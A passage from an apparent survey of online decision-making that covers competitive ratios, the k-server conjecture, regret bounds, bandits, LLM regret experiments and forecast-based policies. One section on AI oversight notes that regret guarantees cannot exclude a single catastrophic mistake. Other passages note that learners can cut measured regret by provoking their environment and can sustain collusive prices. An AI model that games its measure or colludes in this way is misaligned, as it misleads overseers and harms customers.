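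Randomization helps a great deal if the adversary is oblivious. Suppose all states are at distance 1 from each other, and each step puts a penalty on one state, drawn at random, that is large enough to make leaving better than staying. Wherever the agent is, it has to move with probability 1/N at each step. A planner that knows the sequence goes to the state that will be penalized last, and moves again only when all N states have been penalized. This takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) steps on average, so the agent makes about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N moves for each of the planner's. This ratio is about 2.9 for ten states and 7.5 for a thousand.

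The sum grows like the logarithm of N, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that the best randomized ratio grows at least this fast for every arrangement of distances. They also proved that for some arrangements it grows like the square of the logarithm. Earlier randomized algorithms achieve the squared logarithm for all distances, so the new result settles the worst case up to a constant factor. Going from ten states to a thousand multiplies the logarithm by 3 and its square by 9, while the deterministic ratio rises more than a hundredfold.

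### Several servers

The *k-server problem* shows how much a guarantee can improve when the problem has structure. An agent controls k servers, such as repair crews, located at points with known distances between them. Requests arrive one at a time, each at a single point, and the agent must immediately move a server there if none is present. The agent aims to minimize the total distance its servers travel. Paging is the special case in which all distances are equal.

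This is a metrical task system whose states are the possible sets of server positions. With ten servers and 100 points, there are about 17 trillion states, so the general ratio is about 35 trillion. Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator, who introduced the problem in 1988, conjectured that the best deterministic ratio is k, the number of servers, or 10 here.

The work function algorithm was the leading candidate for achieving it. A small example shows how the algorithm works. Points A and B are 3 apart, and C is 5 from both. Two servers start at A and C, and the requests are B, A, B. The table gives the work function for each pair of positions after each request.

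| Request | w(A, C) | w(B, C) | w(A, B) | Scores of the agent's options | Server moved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 5 | – | – | – |
| B | 6 | 3 | 5 | (B, C): 3 + 3 = 6; (A, B): 5 + 5 = 10 | A to B | 3 |
| A | 6 | 9 | 5 | (A, C): 6 + 3 = 9; (A, B): 5 + 5 = 10 | B to A | 3 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 5 | (B, C): 9 + 3 = 12; (A, B): 5 + 5 = 10 | C to B | 5 |

A request leaves the work function unchanged for pairs that include the requested point. For any other pair, the planner must have had a server at that point and then moved it away. After the first request, for example, w(A, C) is 6 because the planner had to send the server from A to B and back.

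The agent sends the nearby server twice and then brings over the distant one, moving its servers a total distance of 11. The planner brings the distant server over at the first request, for a total distance of 5. After that, neither has to move a server for requests at A or B. An agent that always sends the nearest server would move it a distance of 3 for every further request, for as long as requests alternated between A and B.

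### The proof of the k-server conjecture

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved in 1995 that the work function algorithm has a ratio of at most 2k − 1. For three decades, the exact value k was known only in special cases, such as two servers or points on a line. Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński (2026), in *The k-server conjecture is true*, proved it for every k and every set of distances. Their theorem is that, on every sequence of requests,

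cost of the algorithm ≤ k · OPT + cl(C₀),

where cl(C₀) is the sum of the distances between all pairs of servers at the start. In the example, the bound is 2 × 5 + 5 = 15, and the agent paid 11. The additive term can matter. If ten servers start 100 apart from each other, it is 4,500, which is as large as k · OPT until the planner's own cost passes 450.

The proof uses the largest increase in the work function at each request, over all sets of positions. An older lemma shows that the agent's total cost, plus the final value of the work function at the agent's positions, is at most the sum of these increases. In the example, the largest increases are 6, 6 and 4. Their sum is 16, which equals the agent's cost of 11 plus the final value of 5. If the sum is always at most (k + 1) · OPT plus a constant, the theorem follows, because subtracting the final value removes at least OPT.

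To prove that limit, Coester and colleagues needed a *potential function*, a running total used like the count of inversions in the move-to-front proof. It must start at −cl(C₀), grow at each request by at least the largest increase in the work function, and never exceed (k + 1) · w(X) − cl(X) for any set of positions X. Earlier researchers had found suitable functions only for particular cases.

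The new one comes from rewriting the work function in algebra. Calculating a work function means adding distances and taking the minimum of the results. If a power zᵃ stands for each distance a, multiplying powers adds the distances, and the lowest exponent in a sum of powers is their minimum. For two servers that start at s₁ and s₂ and end at x and y, a 2 × 2 determinant has the form

γ · z^(d(s₁,x) + d(s₂,y)) − γ′ · z^(d(s₁,y) + d(s₂,x)).

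The determinant has one term for each of the two ways to match servers to destinations, and its lowest exponent is the lower of the two matching costs. The symbols γ and γ′ differ so that the terms don't cancel when the costs are equal. Coester and colleagues keep one column of k entries for every point and update the columns at each request so that the determinant of any k columns still gives the work function at those k points.

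The potential function comes from a larger matrix, made from the products of pairs of the original columns, each divided by a power of z set by the distance between the two points. The potential is the lowest exponent of z among the full-size determinants of this matrix. Among all the pairwise products of k columns, each column occurs k + 1 times, because it appears twice in its own square and once with each of the other k − 1 columns. The determinant of all these products is therefore the original determinant raised to the power k + 1. This gives the factor k + 1 in the limit, and hence the ratio k.

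The authors designed a potential function for three servers and proved, without AI, that it works. Discussions with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped them understand the function better, and they then designed a more symmetric version. ChatGPT 6 Astra used this version to derive an algebraic proof for any number of servers. The authors supplied the representation by columns, and the model adapted its proof to it. The model also helped draft parts of the paper, which the authors revised.

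An earlier attempt to automate the search came close in one case. In *k-server-bench* (Brilliantov, Bamas and Abbé, 2026), AI agents wrote candidate potential functions as programs, and a checker tested them against large sets of inequalities. For four servers among six evenly spaced points on a circle, the best human-designed function violated 17 of about 7 million inequalities, and the best agent-written one violated 3. Satisfying every inequality would not have been a proof, because the test covered only six of the circle's infinitely many points. The agents also made little progress, even with three servers, unless restricted to a known template. The successful proof started from a new human-designed function and a new way of writing the problem.

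The known ways to run the work function algorithm need time and memory that grow either exponentially with k or with the number of past requests. The Harmonic algorithm needs much less of both, because it keeps no record and picks a server at random, with probability inversely proportional to its distance from the request. Huang (2026) proved in *The HARMONIC Online k-Server Algorithm Is poly(k)-Competitive* that Harmonic's ratio is at most 2k⁴. The previous bound was exponential in k. Huang suggested the kind of matching to use between the agent's servers and the adversary's. GPT-6 Astra combined it with ideas from electrical networks to prove the result for a special class of distances, and the two then extended the proof to all distances. For ten servers, Harmonic's ratio is between 55 and 20,000, compared with 10 for the work function algorithm, so using Harmonic to save computation may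 mean accepting a much weaker guarantee.

### The randomized conjecture

A second conjecture was that randomized algorithms facing an oblivious adversary can always achieve a ratio proportional to log k, as they can in paging. Researchers had suspected this since the early 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Refute a Widespread Belief About Online Algorithms* (2023). Bubeck and colleagues refuted it by constructing sets of k + 1 points for which the best ratio grows at least as fast as (log k)².

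With k servers on k + 1 points, exactly one point is always empty. The adversary can force this gap to move where it wants by repeatedly requesting the points elsewhere. In the construction, the gap must cross a network by one of two long routes. In the middle section, the adversary repeatedly tosses a coin to pick a route, and the gap must advance if it is on that route. Whichever route the agent chooses, it has to advance on about half the tosses. After m tosses, one route has usually come up about √m fewer times than the other, and the adversary then forces the gap onto that route for the rest of the way. The planner knew the tosses in advance, so it was on that route from the start.

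This advantage is small, but the construction repeats it at many scales by replacing each link of the network with a smaller copy of the whole network. If the ratio at one scale is C, the ratio at the next is C plus a multiple of √C. After w scales, the ratio is proportional to w². The number of points grows exponentially with w, so w is proportional to log k and the ratio is proportional to (log k)².

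For some time, it was unclear whether any randomized algorithm could come near this bound for all distances. *Randomized k-server in polynomial time* (Coester and Cosson, 2026) still listed as open whether the ratio could grow more slowly than k. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a ratio proportional to (log k)² is always achievable (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The best worst-case ratio against an oblivious adversary is therefore (log k)², up to a constant factor. Against an adaptive adversary, randomization does not help, and the best ratio is k.

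The two conjectures thus turned out differently. The deterministic ratio depends only on the number of servers, but the randomized ratio also depends on the distances. An agent that randomizes therefore needs to know those distances to know how good its guarantee is.

### What the model takes for granted

The work function algorithm requires no forecast, but it does require what every state would have cost at each step, including the states the agent was not in. A firm that learns a depot's running costs only by operating there therefore cannot calculate the work function.

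The agent must also know the distances, because misjudging the cost of a move in either direction weakens the guarantee. Suppose the firm with two depots believes that moving costs 10 and therefore waits until it has paid 20. If moving actually costs 40, the same adversary makes the firm pay 120 per round trip while the planner pays 20, a ratio of 6 instead of 3. If moving costs 2, the firm pays 44 and the planner 4, a ratio of 11. Overestimating the cost of a move can therefore be worse than underestimating it.

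Every distance between states is finite and the same in both directions, so an agent that enters a state can always go back by moving the same distance. If the agent cannot leave the new state, waiting to move until the evidence reaches twice the distance gives no comparable protection.

Another condition is that only the agent's own decisions change its state. In the *k-taxi problem*, each request consists of a pick-up point and a destination. Only the distance driven to the pick-up point counts against the agent, but the ride leaves the taxi at the passenger's destination. *The Online k-Taxi Problem Is Competitive on All Metrics* (Coester, Huang and Poon, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm with ratio 9^(k−1) against an adaptive online adversary, and no algorithm can have a ratio below 2^k − 1. The best ratio for ten taxis is therefore at least 1,023, compared with 10 for ten servers.

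Finally, the planner faces the same costs as the agent did, even if the agent's behaviour caused them. Suppose a competitor follows the firm and drives up costs by 1 a day at whichever depot the firm uses. Each round trip takes 40 days and costs the firm 60, while OPT is 20 because the planner can use the depot that the competitor has left alone. But the competitor would have followed a real planner too, so nobody could have spent less than 40.

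The error can also make the agent look better. Suppose that for 100 days A costs 1 a day and B costs nothing, so the firm pays 30 and the planner pays 10. If a mistake by the firm on the first day adds 5 a day to the cost of both depots, the firm pays 530 and the planner pays 510. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.04, although the mistake cost the firm 500.

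## The case for comparison with the best fixed policy

Suppose a fair coin decides each day which of two actions incurs a loss of 1 and which incurs 0, and an agent has to act before the toss. Over 100 days, every agent loses 50 on average. An all-knowing planner loses nothing, so without one-step lookahead, no agent can come near the planner's result or guarantee a finite competitive ratio.

The best fixed action is a more reasonable standard. Over 100 tosses, whichever action does better has a total loss of about 46 on average, so every agent has an expected regret of about 4. Over 10,000 tosses, expected regret rises to about 40, but regret per toss falls from 0.04 to 0.004. The example also shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

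Some algorithms achieve this rate on every sequence of costs, including those an oblivious adversary designs to defeat them. Their average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, a property known as *no regret*. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* calls this property, in a sense, a lower bound on rationality, because an agent that always makes the best response to its circumstances also has no regret. An agent without this property keeps falling further behind some simple rule it could have followed from the start.

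### Multiplicative weights

The standard way to achieve no regret is the *multiplicative weights* algorithm. An agent has N actions, often called experts because each may consist of following one adviser. It gives every action a weight of 1 at the start, and in each round it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees what every action cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates each weight by the rule

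new weight = old weight · e^(−η · cost),

where η is a positive number, the learning rate. In the version that Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, describe, the agent instead raises the weights of experts that were right, which leads to the same probabilities.

The table follows two experts for six rounds, with η chosen so that a cost of 1 halves the weight.

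| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of choosing A | Cost of A | Cost of B | Agent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The agent's total loss is 2.28 and B's is 1, so the agent's regret is 1.28. B's failure in round 3 adds a lot to the agent's loss, but it moves the agent only part of the way back towards A.

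The random choice is essential because an adversary who can predict the agent's choices can assign a loss of 1 to whichever of two actions the agent is about to take and 0 to the other. The agent's total loss over T rounds is then T. The total losses of the two actions add up to T, so one of them has a total loss of at most T/2, and the agent's regret is at least T/2.

The proof of the regret bound tracks W, the sum of all the weights. If the agent's expected cost in a round is c, the update multiplies W by at most e^(−ηc + η²/2). Let L be the agent's expected total cost and L* the total cost of the best action. After T rounds, W is at most N · e^(−ηL + η²T/2). But W is also at least the weight of the best action, which is e^(−ηL*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

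L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The first term is large when the learning rate η is low, because the agent is slow to drop bad actions, and the second is large when η is high, because the agent overreacts to single rounds. The best choice is η = √(2 ln N / T), which keeps regret to at most √(2T ln N).

The number of actions has surprisingly little effect on the regret bound. The agent with 1,024 configurations, whose best deterministic ratio in a metrical task system was 2,047, has regret of at most 372 over 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.04 per round. The regret bound looks much better mainly because its comparator must keep one configuration throughout.

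### When every fixed policy is bad

That restriction is also the measure's main weakness. If half of all days are cold, a controller that makes the wrong heating decision on half of all days has no regret, because leaving the heating always on or always off would be wrong just as often.

The obvious remedy is to add better policies to the comparison, such as heating the building whenever the previous day was cold. The bound grows only with the logarithm of N, so adding a few more policies raises it only slightly. But with two actions there are 2^T possible sequences of choices. If all of them count as policies, the bound becomes about 1.18T, which is useless because the agent can never lose more than T.

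A class between these extremes can still give a useful bound. Over 10,000 rounds, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ sequences switch between two actions at most five times. Regret against the best of them is at most about 916, or 0.09 per round, compared with 118 against the best single action. An agent can get a similar effect without storing all those sequences if it redistributes a small share of the total weight among all actions after each round.

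*Dynamic regret* uses the strongest comparator of this kind, which takes the best action in every round. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for environments that change over time. If switching actions carries no penalty, this comparator is the all-knowing planner again. The coin-toss example shows that no agent can guarantee low dynamic regret in general, so a guarantee needs some limit on how much the environment changes. A common limit caps the total change over all rounds, where the change from one round to the next is the largest change in any action's average reward.

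*Interval regret* is the highest regret over any run of consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed action for that run. It is high for agents that adapt too slowly. Suppose that over 1,000 rounds, action A has a loss of 0 per round in the first half and 1 per round in the second, while B has the reverse. With the learning rate that minimizes its regret bound, multiplicative weights has a total loss of about 19 in the first half and 482 in the second. Either fixed action has a total loss of 500, so the agent's ordinary regret is about 1. Its regret over the second half alone is 482, because A did so much better in the first half that the agent keeps choosing it almost to the end. If the agent never lets an action's probability fall below 1 in 1,000, it becomes equally likely to choose A and B about 190 rounds after the change instead of 500.

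### When the agent's choices change what it faces

All these comparators are judged on the costs the agent encountered. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) defines regret as the gap to the best single action "keeping history fixed". Keeping history fixed is reasonable for an agent that responds to the weather, but if other people or programs react to the agent, a different policy would have led to a different history.

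Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed *policy regret* in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It is the agent's loss minus the loss it would have incurred by following the best fixed policy from the start, with the environment reacting to that policy.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two firms share a loading dock, and each day each firm either keeps to its allotted time or overruns. If both keep to their time, each loses 1, and if both overrun, each loses 2. If only one overruns, it loses 0 and the other loses 3. The agent decides for one firm. The other firm keeps to its time on the first day and then copies the agent's choice from the day before. The table shows the results after 100 days.

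| Agent's policy | Agent's cost | Best fixed action on the same history | Regret | Best fixed policy from the start | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrun | 198 | 198 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Always keep to its share | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Overrunning lowers the agent's loss that day by 1 whatever the neighbour does, so the agent's ordinary regret equals the number of days on which it keeps to its share. Any algorithm with low ordinary regret must therefore overrun almost every day. Its loss is then nearly twice what it needs to be, and its policy regret grows by almost 1 a day for as long as the arrangement lasts. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive.

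Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can reduce its regret by provoking the environment into giving every action a high loss. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The competitive ratio has the same flaw, as the example of the two depots showed.

Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary picks an action that the agent takes in the first round with some probability p > 0. If the agent takes it, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0. The agent's expected loss is about pT, while always playing any other action would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round once the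 first move is made. The agent could not have known which first move to avoid, and it cannot undo that move afterwards. This difficulty comes up again in the discussion of irreversible mistakes.

A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The agent divides time into blocks longer than m, repeats one action throughout each block, and treats the block's average cost as a single observation. At the loading dock, with ten-day blocks, an agent that keeps to its share has an average daily cost of 1.0 if it also did so in the previous block, and 1.2 otherwise. If it overruns, the averages are 1.8 and 2.0. Keeping to its share now looks better by 0.8 in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from block averages will learn to do so. Using blocks slows learning, however. If an algorithm has ordinary regret of order √T, the version with blocks has policy regret of order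 T^(2/3).

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a standard model of two competing sellers, agents with no regret in the ordinary sense can sustain arbitrarily high collusive prices. Low regret thus permits cooperation at the customers' expense, even though it rules out cooperation that would benefit both firms at the loading dock. A stricter measure, *swap regret*, is how much better an agent would have done by replacing every use of one action with another, for example by charging 9 whenever it charged 10. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, agents with no swap regret can't collude in this way. But swap regret still keeps the history fixed, so it doesn't solve the problem at the loading dock.

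### Switching costs when the agent sees only its own result

Multiplicative weights requires the cost of every action, including those the agent didn't take. In a *bandit* problem, the agent sees only the cost of the action it took. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding et al., 2013) gives the example of an investor who buys advice from one of k financial experts each day and never learns what the others recommended.

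If switching is free, this lack of information does little harm. The best achievable regret is of order √(Tk), compared with √(T log k) for an investor who sees everyone's advice. A charge of 1 per switch doesn't change the rate for an investor who sees everyone's advice, because they can learn about the other experts without hiring them and so rarely need to switch. But an investor who faces both difficulties has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

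Dekel and colleagues prove this with an adversary that makes the costs of all actions rise and fall together but keeps one action's cost lower than the rest by a small amount ε. An agent that stays with one action can't tell whether a low cost is due to the action or to the shared fluctuation. It learns something only by switching and comparing the costs before and after. Finding the better action takes about 1/ε² switches, while never finding it adds about εT to the agent's total cost. The two are equal at ε = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3).

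To create the shared movement, the adversary links each day's level to the level on an earlier day, where the gap in days is a power of two. This avoids two problems. If the levels were independent, the agent could average out the fluctuations over long stretches without switching often. If each level differed from the previous day's by a small random step, the costs would eventually drift out of the permitted range.

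*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) improves on the simple algorithm that repeats an action throughout each block, which had seemed to match the lower bound. With a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret is of order (T/log T)^(2/3), slightly lower than simple blocks can achieve. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to observations close to a switch. To prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate, Gan uses a refined version of Dekel and colleagues' adversary.

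### What a regret bound would give an overseer

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post on his blog AI Alignment, Paul Christiano considered what such guarantees would offer someone overseeing an AI system and why the usual comparison class is too weak.

Suppose an AI assistant chooses among 1,000 policies, and after each decision an overseer can judge what every policy would have done, scoring a mistake as 1. If one of the policies makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, multiplicative weights will make at most about 422 on average. This bound holds even if the overseer doesn't know which policy is the good one and the decisions don't resemble those the developers tested. An ordinary test gives no such assurance, because it measures performance only on the kinds of cases it includes. However, the overseer has to keep judging decisions after the system is in use, and the bound limits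 only the number of mistakes, so it can't rule out a particular mistake that would be catastrophic.

The bound is also only as good as the best of the 1,000 policies. If they all mishandle the same kind of request, the assistant can do so every time and have no regret. The bound takes the requests as given, although an assistant that gives confusing answers may receive harder questions later. Policy regret compares the assistant with what a better policy would have achieved from the start, but the overseer can't calculate it from the record alone.

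*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) gives a bound of this type for language-model coding agents. An algorithm chooses among K ways of steering the model and receives hints about how well each will work. The main term of its regret is of order √(KV), where V is the total squared error of the hints, weighted by task length. On two coding benchmarks, the algorithm did better than keeping one way of steering throughout. The guarantee covers the choice among the K candidates, not whether any of them makes the agent write good code.

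### Measured regret in language models

A language model has no regret bound, but researchers can measure its regret. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, did so mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Before each round, the model read the losses of all actions in earlier rounds and gave a probability for each action. The prompt didn't mention regret. To judge from a finite run whether regret was growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, they tested whether average regret fell in more than half the rounds and estimated the growth rate of regret by regression.

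In most settings, including random losses, steady trends, cycles and repeated games, regret grew more slowly than T and was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. GPT-4 also did well when the better of two actions alternated exactly, because it detected the pattern. But when noise made the alternation less predictable, the results no longer ruled out regret proportional to T.

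GPT-4 also failed against an adaptive adversary that assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model had given the higher probability, and 0 to the other. An agent that always gives one action a 70% probability has an expected loss of 7 per round against this adversary, while the better fixed action has an average loss of at most 5. To keep regret low, the agent must keep its probabilities close to 50% each, even when one action has done better recently.

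Training can improve these results. In the 2025 work on post-training, Park and colleagues had models attempt each task several times, then trained them to imitate the attempts with the lowest regret. Regret fell in models up to GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different lengths and numbers of actions. A very small network trained this way came close to reproducing multiplicative weights without being shown the algorithm. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on runs of 50 steps matched standard bandit algorithms over 300. When the reward distribution differed from training, however, models trained on feedback from the environment varied more in their worst cases. Such an improvement is therefore weaker than a bound that holds for every input.

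In more recent tests, a model's regret depended heavily on what it kept track of. Anand and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the predictions of four experts in each round. With only the history, it had about as much regret as an agent that takes a majority vote or follows the previous winner. Its regret fell significantly when it could write itself a short note after each round. The notes recorded how often each expert had been right, which is the information that multiplicative weights uses.

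In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study agents that predict the next event and choose their action based on that prediction, with some randomness. They prove that if the predictor can use the whole history, an arbitrarily small change to its predictions is enough to guarantee that average regret goes to zero. They also prove that if it can use only a fixed number of recent events, no small change is enough for some predictors.

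Models can also bring in misleading assumptions. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) had models choose repeatedly among options whose names hinted, sometimes falsely, at which was best. The table shows normalized regret after nine turns with three options.

| Model | Abstract options, helpful names | Abstract options, misleading names | Clothing options, helpful names | Clothing options, misleading names |
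|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

When the clothing had misleading names, OLMo tried only one option and never found out that it was wrong. Gemini tried nearly all three options, so it did slightly worse when the names were helpful and much better when they were misleading. Because a regret bound has to hold whether or not the names are accurate, it favours this kind of behaviour.

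The same problem appears in longer tasks with frontier agents. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model. They carried out their plans reliably, but each agent settled on its own default strategy before it had any experimental results and did not reconsider it. The researchers restarted some runs from the middle with a different strategy and found that better results were possible. The restarts tested the new strategy on the results it produced, as policy regret requires, rather than on the old record. The researchers chose the alternatives themselves and restarted only one run per benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agents typically lose by keeping their default strategies.

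## The case for expected performance under a forecast

Competitive ratios and regret bounds hold for every sequence of events, including those nobody expects. Supporters of average-case evaluation think this protection is usually not worth the performance an agent gives up in common futures to get it. Weather, customers and software faults are rarely adversarial, and most agents have records or experience that show which futures are common. Over thousands of similar decisions, the lost performance adds up, while occasional bad results average out.

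Averages can also explain why a method works well despite a bad worst case. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives the example of QuickSort, which sorts a list by taking the first entry as a pivot, splitting the rest into smaller and larger entries, and repeating the process on each part. On a list of a million entries that is already in order, each split removes only the pivot, so the method needs about 500 billion comparisons. If all orders are equally likely, it needs about 25 million on average. The entries that belong in places i and j of the sorted list, with i < j, are compared only if one of them is the first pivot chosen from places i to j. This has probability 2/(j − i + 1), and summing over all pairs gives the average. But this average depends on the assumption that all orders are equally likely, which can fail in practice because people sometimes sort lists that are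 already in order.

### Renting or buying with a known distribution

Suppose again that skis cost 1 a day to rent and B = 10 to buy. Long records show that 80% of seasons last 3 days and 20% last 30. For a rule that rents for k days and then buys if there is another day, Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an expected cost equivalent to

Σ p(d) · d (over all d ≤ k) + P(D > k) · (k + B),

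where p(d) is the probability of a season of d days. The sum covers seasons that end before the purchase, and the last term covers the rest.

| Rule | Cost of 3-day season | Cost of 30-day season | Expected cost | Ratio to planner's expected cost | Worst ratio in any season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing planner | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent 3 days, then buy | 3 | 13 | 5.0 | 1.14 | 3.25 |
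| Rent 9 days, then buy | 3 | 19 | 6.2 | 1.41 | 1.9 |
| Never buy | 3 | 30 | 8.4 | 1.91 | No limit |
| Buy at once | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.27 | 10 |

A skier still skiing on day 4 knows that the season will last 30 days, so buying skis then is cheaper than continuing to rent. Renting for 9 days before buying, the best deterministic rule in the worst case, costs 24% more on average than buying on day 4. Kim and Fan point out that a single-number forecast can't support buying on day 4. The average season here lasts 8.4 days, and renting for that long costs less than buying skis, so a skier who treated the average as certain would always rent and pay 8.4 on average.

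Kim and Fan call the agent's expected cost divided by the planner's the *expected competitive ratio*. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the ratio in any particular season. The best rule in the table has an expected ratio of 1.14, but if the season ends on day 4, a skier following that rule pays 13 and the planner pays 4.

Even an agent with a perfect forecast of the distribution can pay more than the planner. Suppose seasons last 5 or 20 days with equal probability. The skier's best options are to buy at once or after 5 days. Both cost 10 on average, while the planner pays an average of 7.5. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) uses an example of this form to argue that the best policy for the true distribution is the fairer comparator. The agent's extra cost relative to that policy measures the harm done by a bad forecast, whereas its extra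 cost relative to the planner also includes bad luck that no policy could avoid.

Even knowing only the mean season length μ can help. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) cites a randomized rule that uses this mean and has a ratio of 1 + μ/(2B(e − 2)). With B = 10 and a mean of 3 days, the ratio is about 1.21, compared with 1.58 for the best randomized rule without a forecast. The 1.21 is an average over seasons, and the rule's ratio can reach about 1.70 in a single long season.

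### When the forecast is wrong

If the forecast puts long seasons at 12 days instead of 30, never buying has an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8, slightly less than the 5.0 for buying after 3 days. The policy that minimizes expected cost is therefore never to buy.

If long seasons last 300 days, that policy costs 62.4 on average, and if they last 3,000 days, it costs 602.4. Renting for 9 days and then buying costs 6.2 in both cases. The forecast was right about short seasons and about how often long ones occur, but its error about the length of long seasons can cost the skier any amount. Cui and Dinitz give the same warning about following a forecast without knowing how far off it is. The harm is limited if the policy eventually buys, so a skier who buys after 3 days never pays more than 13. Methods that use a forecast but cap the harm from its errors build on this fact.

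In other problems, even a large error in the forecast does little damage. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a software test that has failed, either because a change broke something or because the test is unreliable. Let b be the probability that the change is at fault. Ignoring the failure loses 120 minutes of a developer's time if the change is at fault, and withdrawing the change loses 60 if it is harmless. Asking a person to decide takes 15 minutes either way. The expected losses are therefore 120b, 60(1 − b) and 15 minutes, so it is best to ignore the failure if b is below 0.125, to withdraw the change if b is above 0.75, and to ask a person otherwise.

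An agent that estimates b at 0.3 when it is 0.5 still makes the right decision. One that estimates 0.8 when the true value is 0.7 withdraws the change and loses an expected 18 minutes instead of 15. No error can add more than 120 minutes, which is the time lost by ignoring a failure when the change is certainly at fault.

A forecast with bounded costs can still be worse than a simple rule. On 169 real test failures at Mozilla, a controller that could also rerun tests cost \$16.18 per failure, and \$14.16 after Vatsa and Eiers corrected its overconfidence. Rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost \$13.23, although the difference between this and the corrected controller was within the margin of error.

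### Random order: the secretary problem

Some guarantees need much less than a full distribution. In the *secretary problem*, an employer interviews n candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each immediately. The employer can only rank the candidates seen so far, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all n.

If an adversary chooses the order, no rule can guarantee a better than 1/n chance of hiring the best of n candidates. Suppose each candidate is better than the last up to some position, and all later ones are worse. The employer can't tell in advance where the improvement will end. Since the chances of stopping at each of the n positions add up to at most 1, at least one of them is at most 1/n, and the adversary puts the best candidate there.

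Now suppose that every order is equally likely. The employer can reject the first r candidates and then accept the first one who is better than everyone before. This succeeds if the best candidate is in some position i after r and the best of the i − 1 earlier candidates was among the first r, since otherwise the employer would already have hired someone. The first event has probability 1/n and the second r/(i − 1). Adding up over all positions gives a success probability of

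(r/n) · [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

For large n, this probability is close to x · ln(1/x), where x = r/n. The probability is highest at x = 1/e, where it is also 1/e, or about 37%. With 100 candidates, an employer who rejects the first 37 has a 37% chance of hiring the best, compared with a guarantee of 1% when an adversary sets the order.

No other rule does better than rejecting every candidate up to a certain point and then accepting the next one who is the best so far. If the i-th of n candidates is the best so far, the chance that they are the best overall is i/n. This chance rises with i, while the chance of succeeding by waiting never rises, so there is a single point from which accepting such a candidate is better than waiting.

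The result holds without any information about how good the candidates are, but only if they apply in random order. If the strongest candidates always apply first, the employer rejects the best one every time.

### Known distributions: the prophet inequality

Suppose instead that a seller receives n independent offers one at a time, knows the probability distribution of each, and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller can find the best policy by working backwards from the last offer, which they should accept if they reach it. They should accept an earlier offer only if it is at least what they can expect from continuing. With three offers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the seller should accept the first if it is at least 62.5 and the second if it is at least 50. The expected reward is 69.5, against 75 for a planner (called the prophet in this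 literature) who sees all three offers in advance.

Roughgarden objects that this policy uses a separate threshold for every offer and depends on the details of every distribution and on their order. A much simpler policy accepts the first offer above a single threshold t. The *prophet inequality* guarantees that some such threshold always secures at least half of the prophet's expected reward. *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) credits the original guarantee to Krengel and Sucheston and the single-threshold version to Samuel-Cahn.

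To prove this, let t be half of the prophet's expected reward, and let p be the probability that at least one offer exceeds t. Let S be the sum, over all offers, of the expected amount by which each exceeds t, counting zero when it doesn't.

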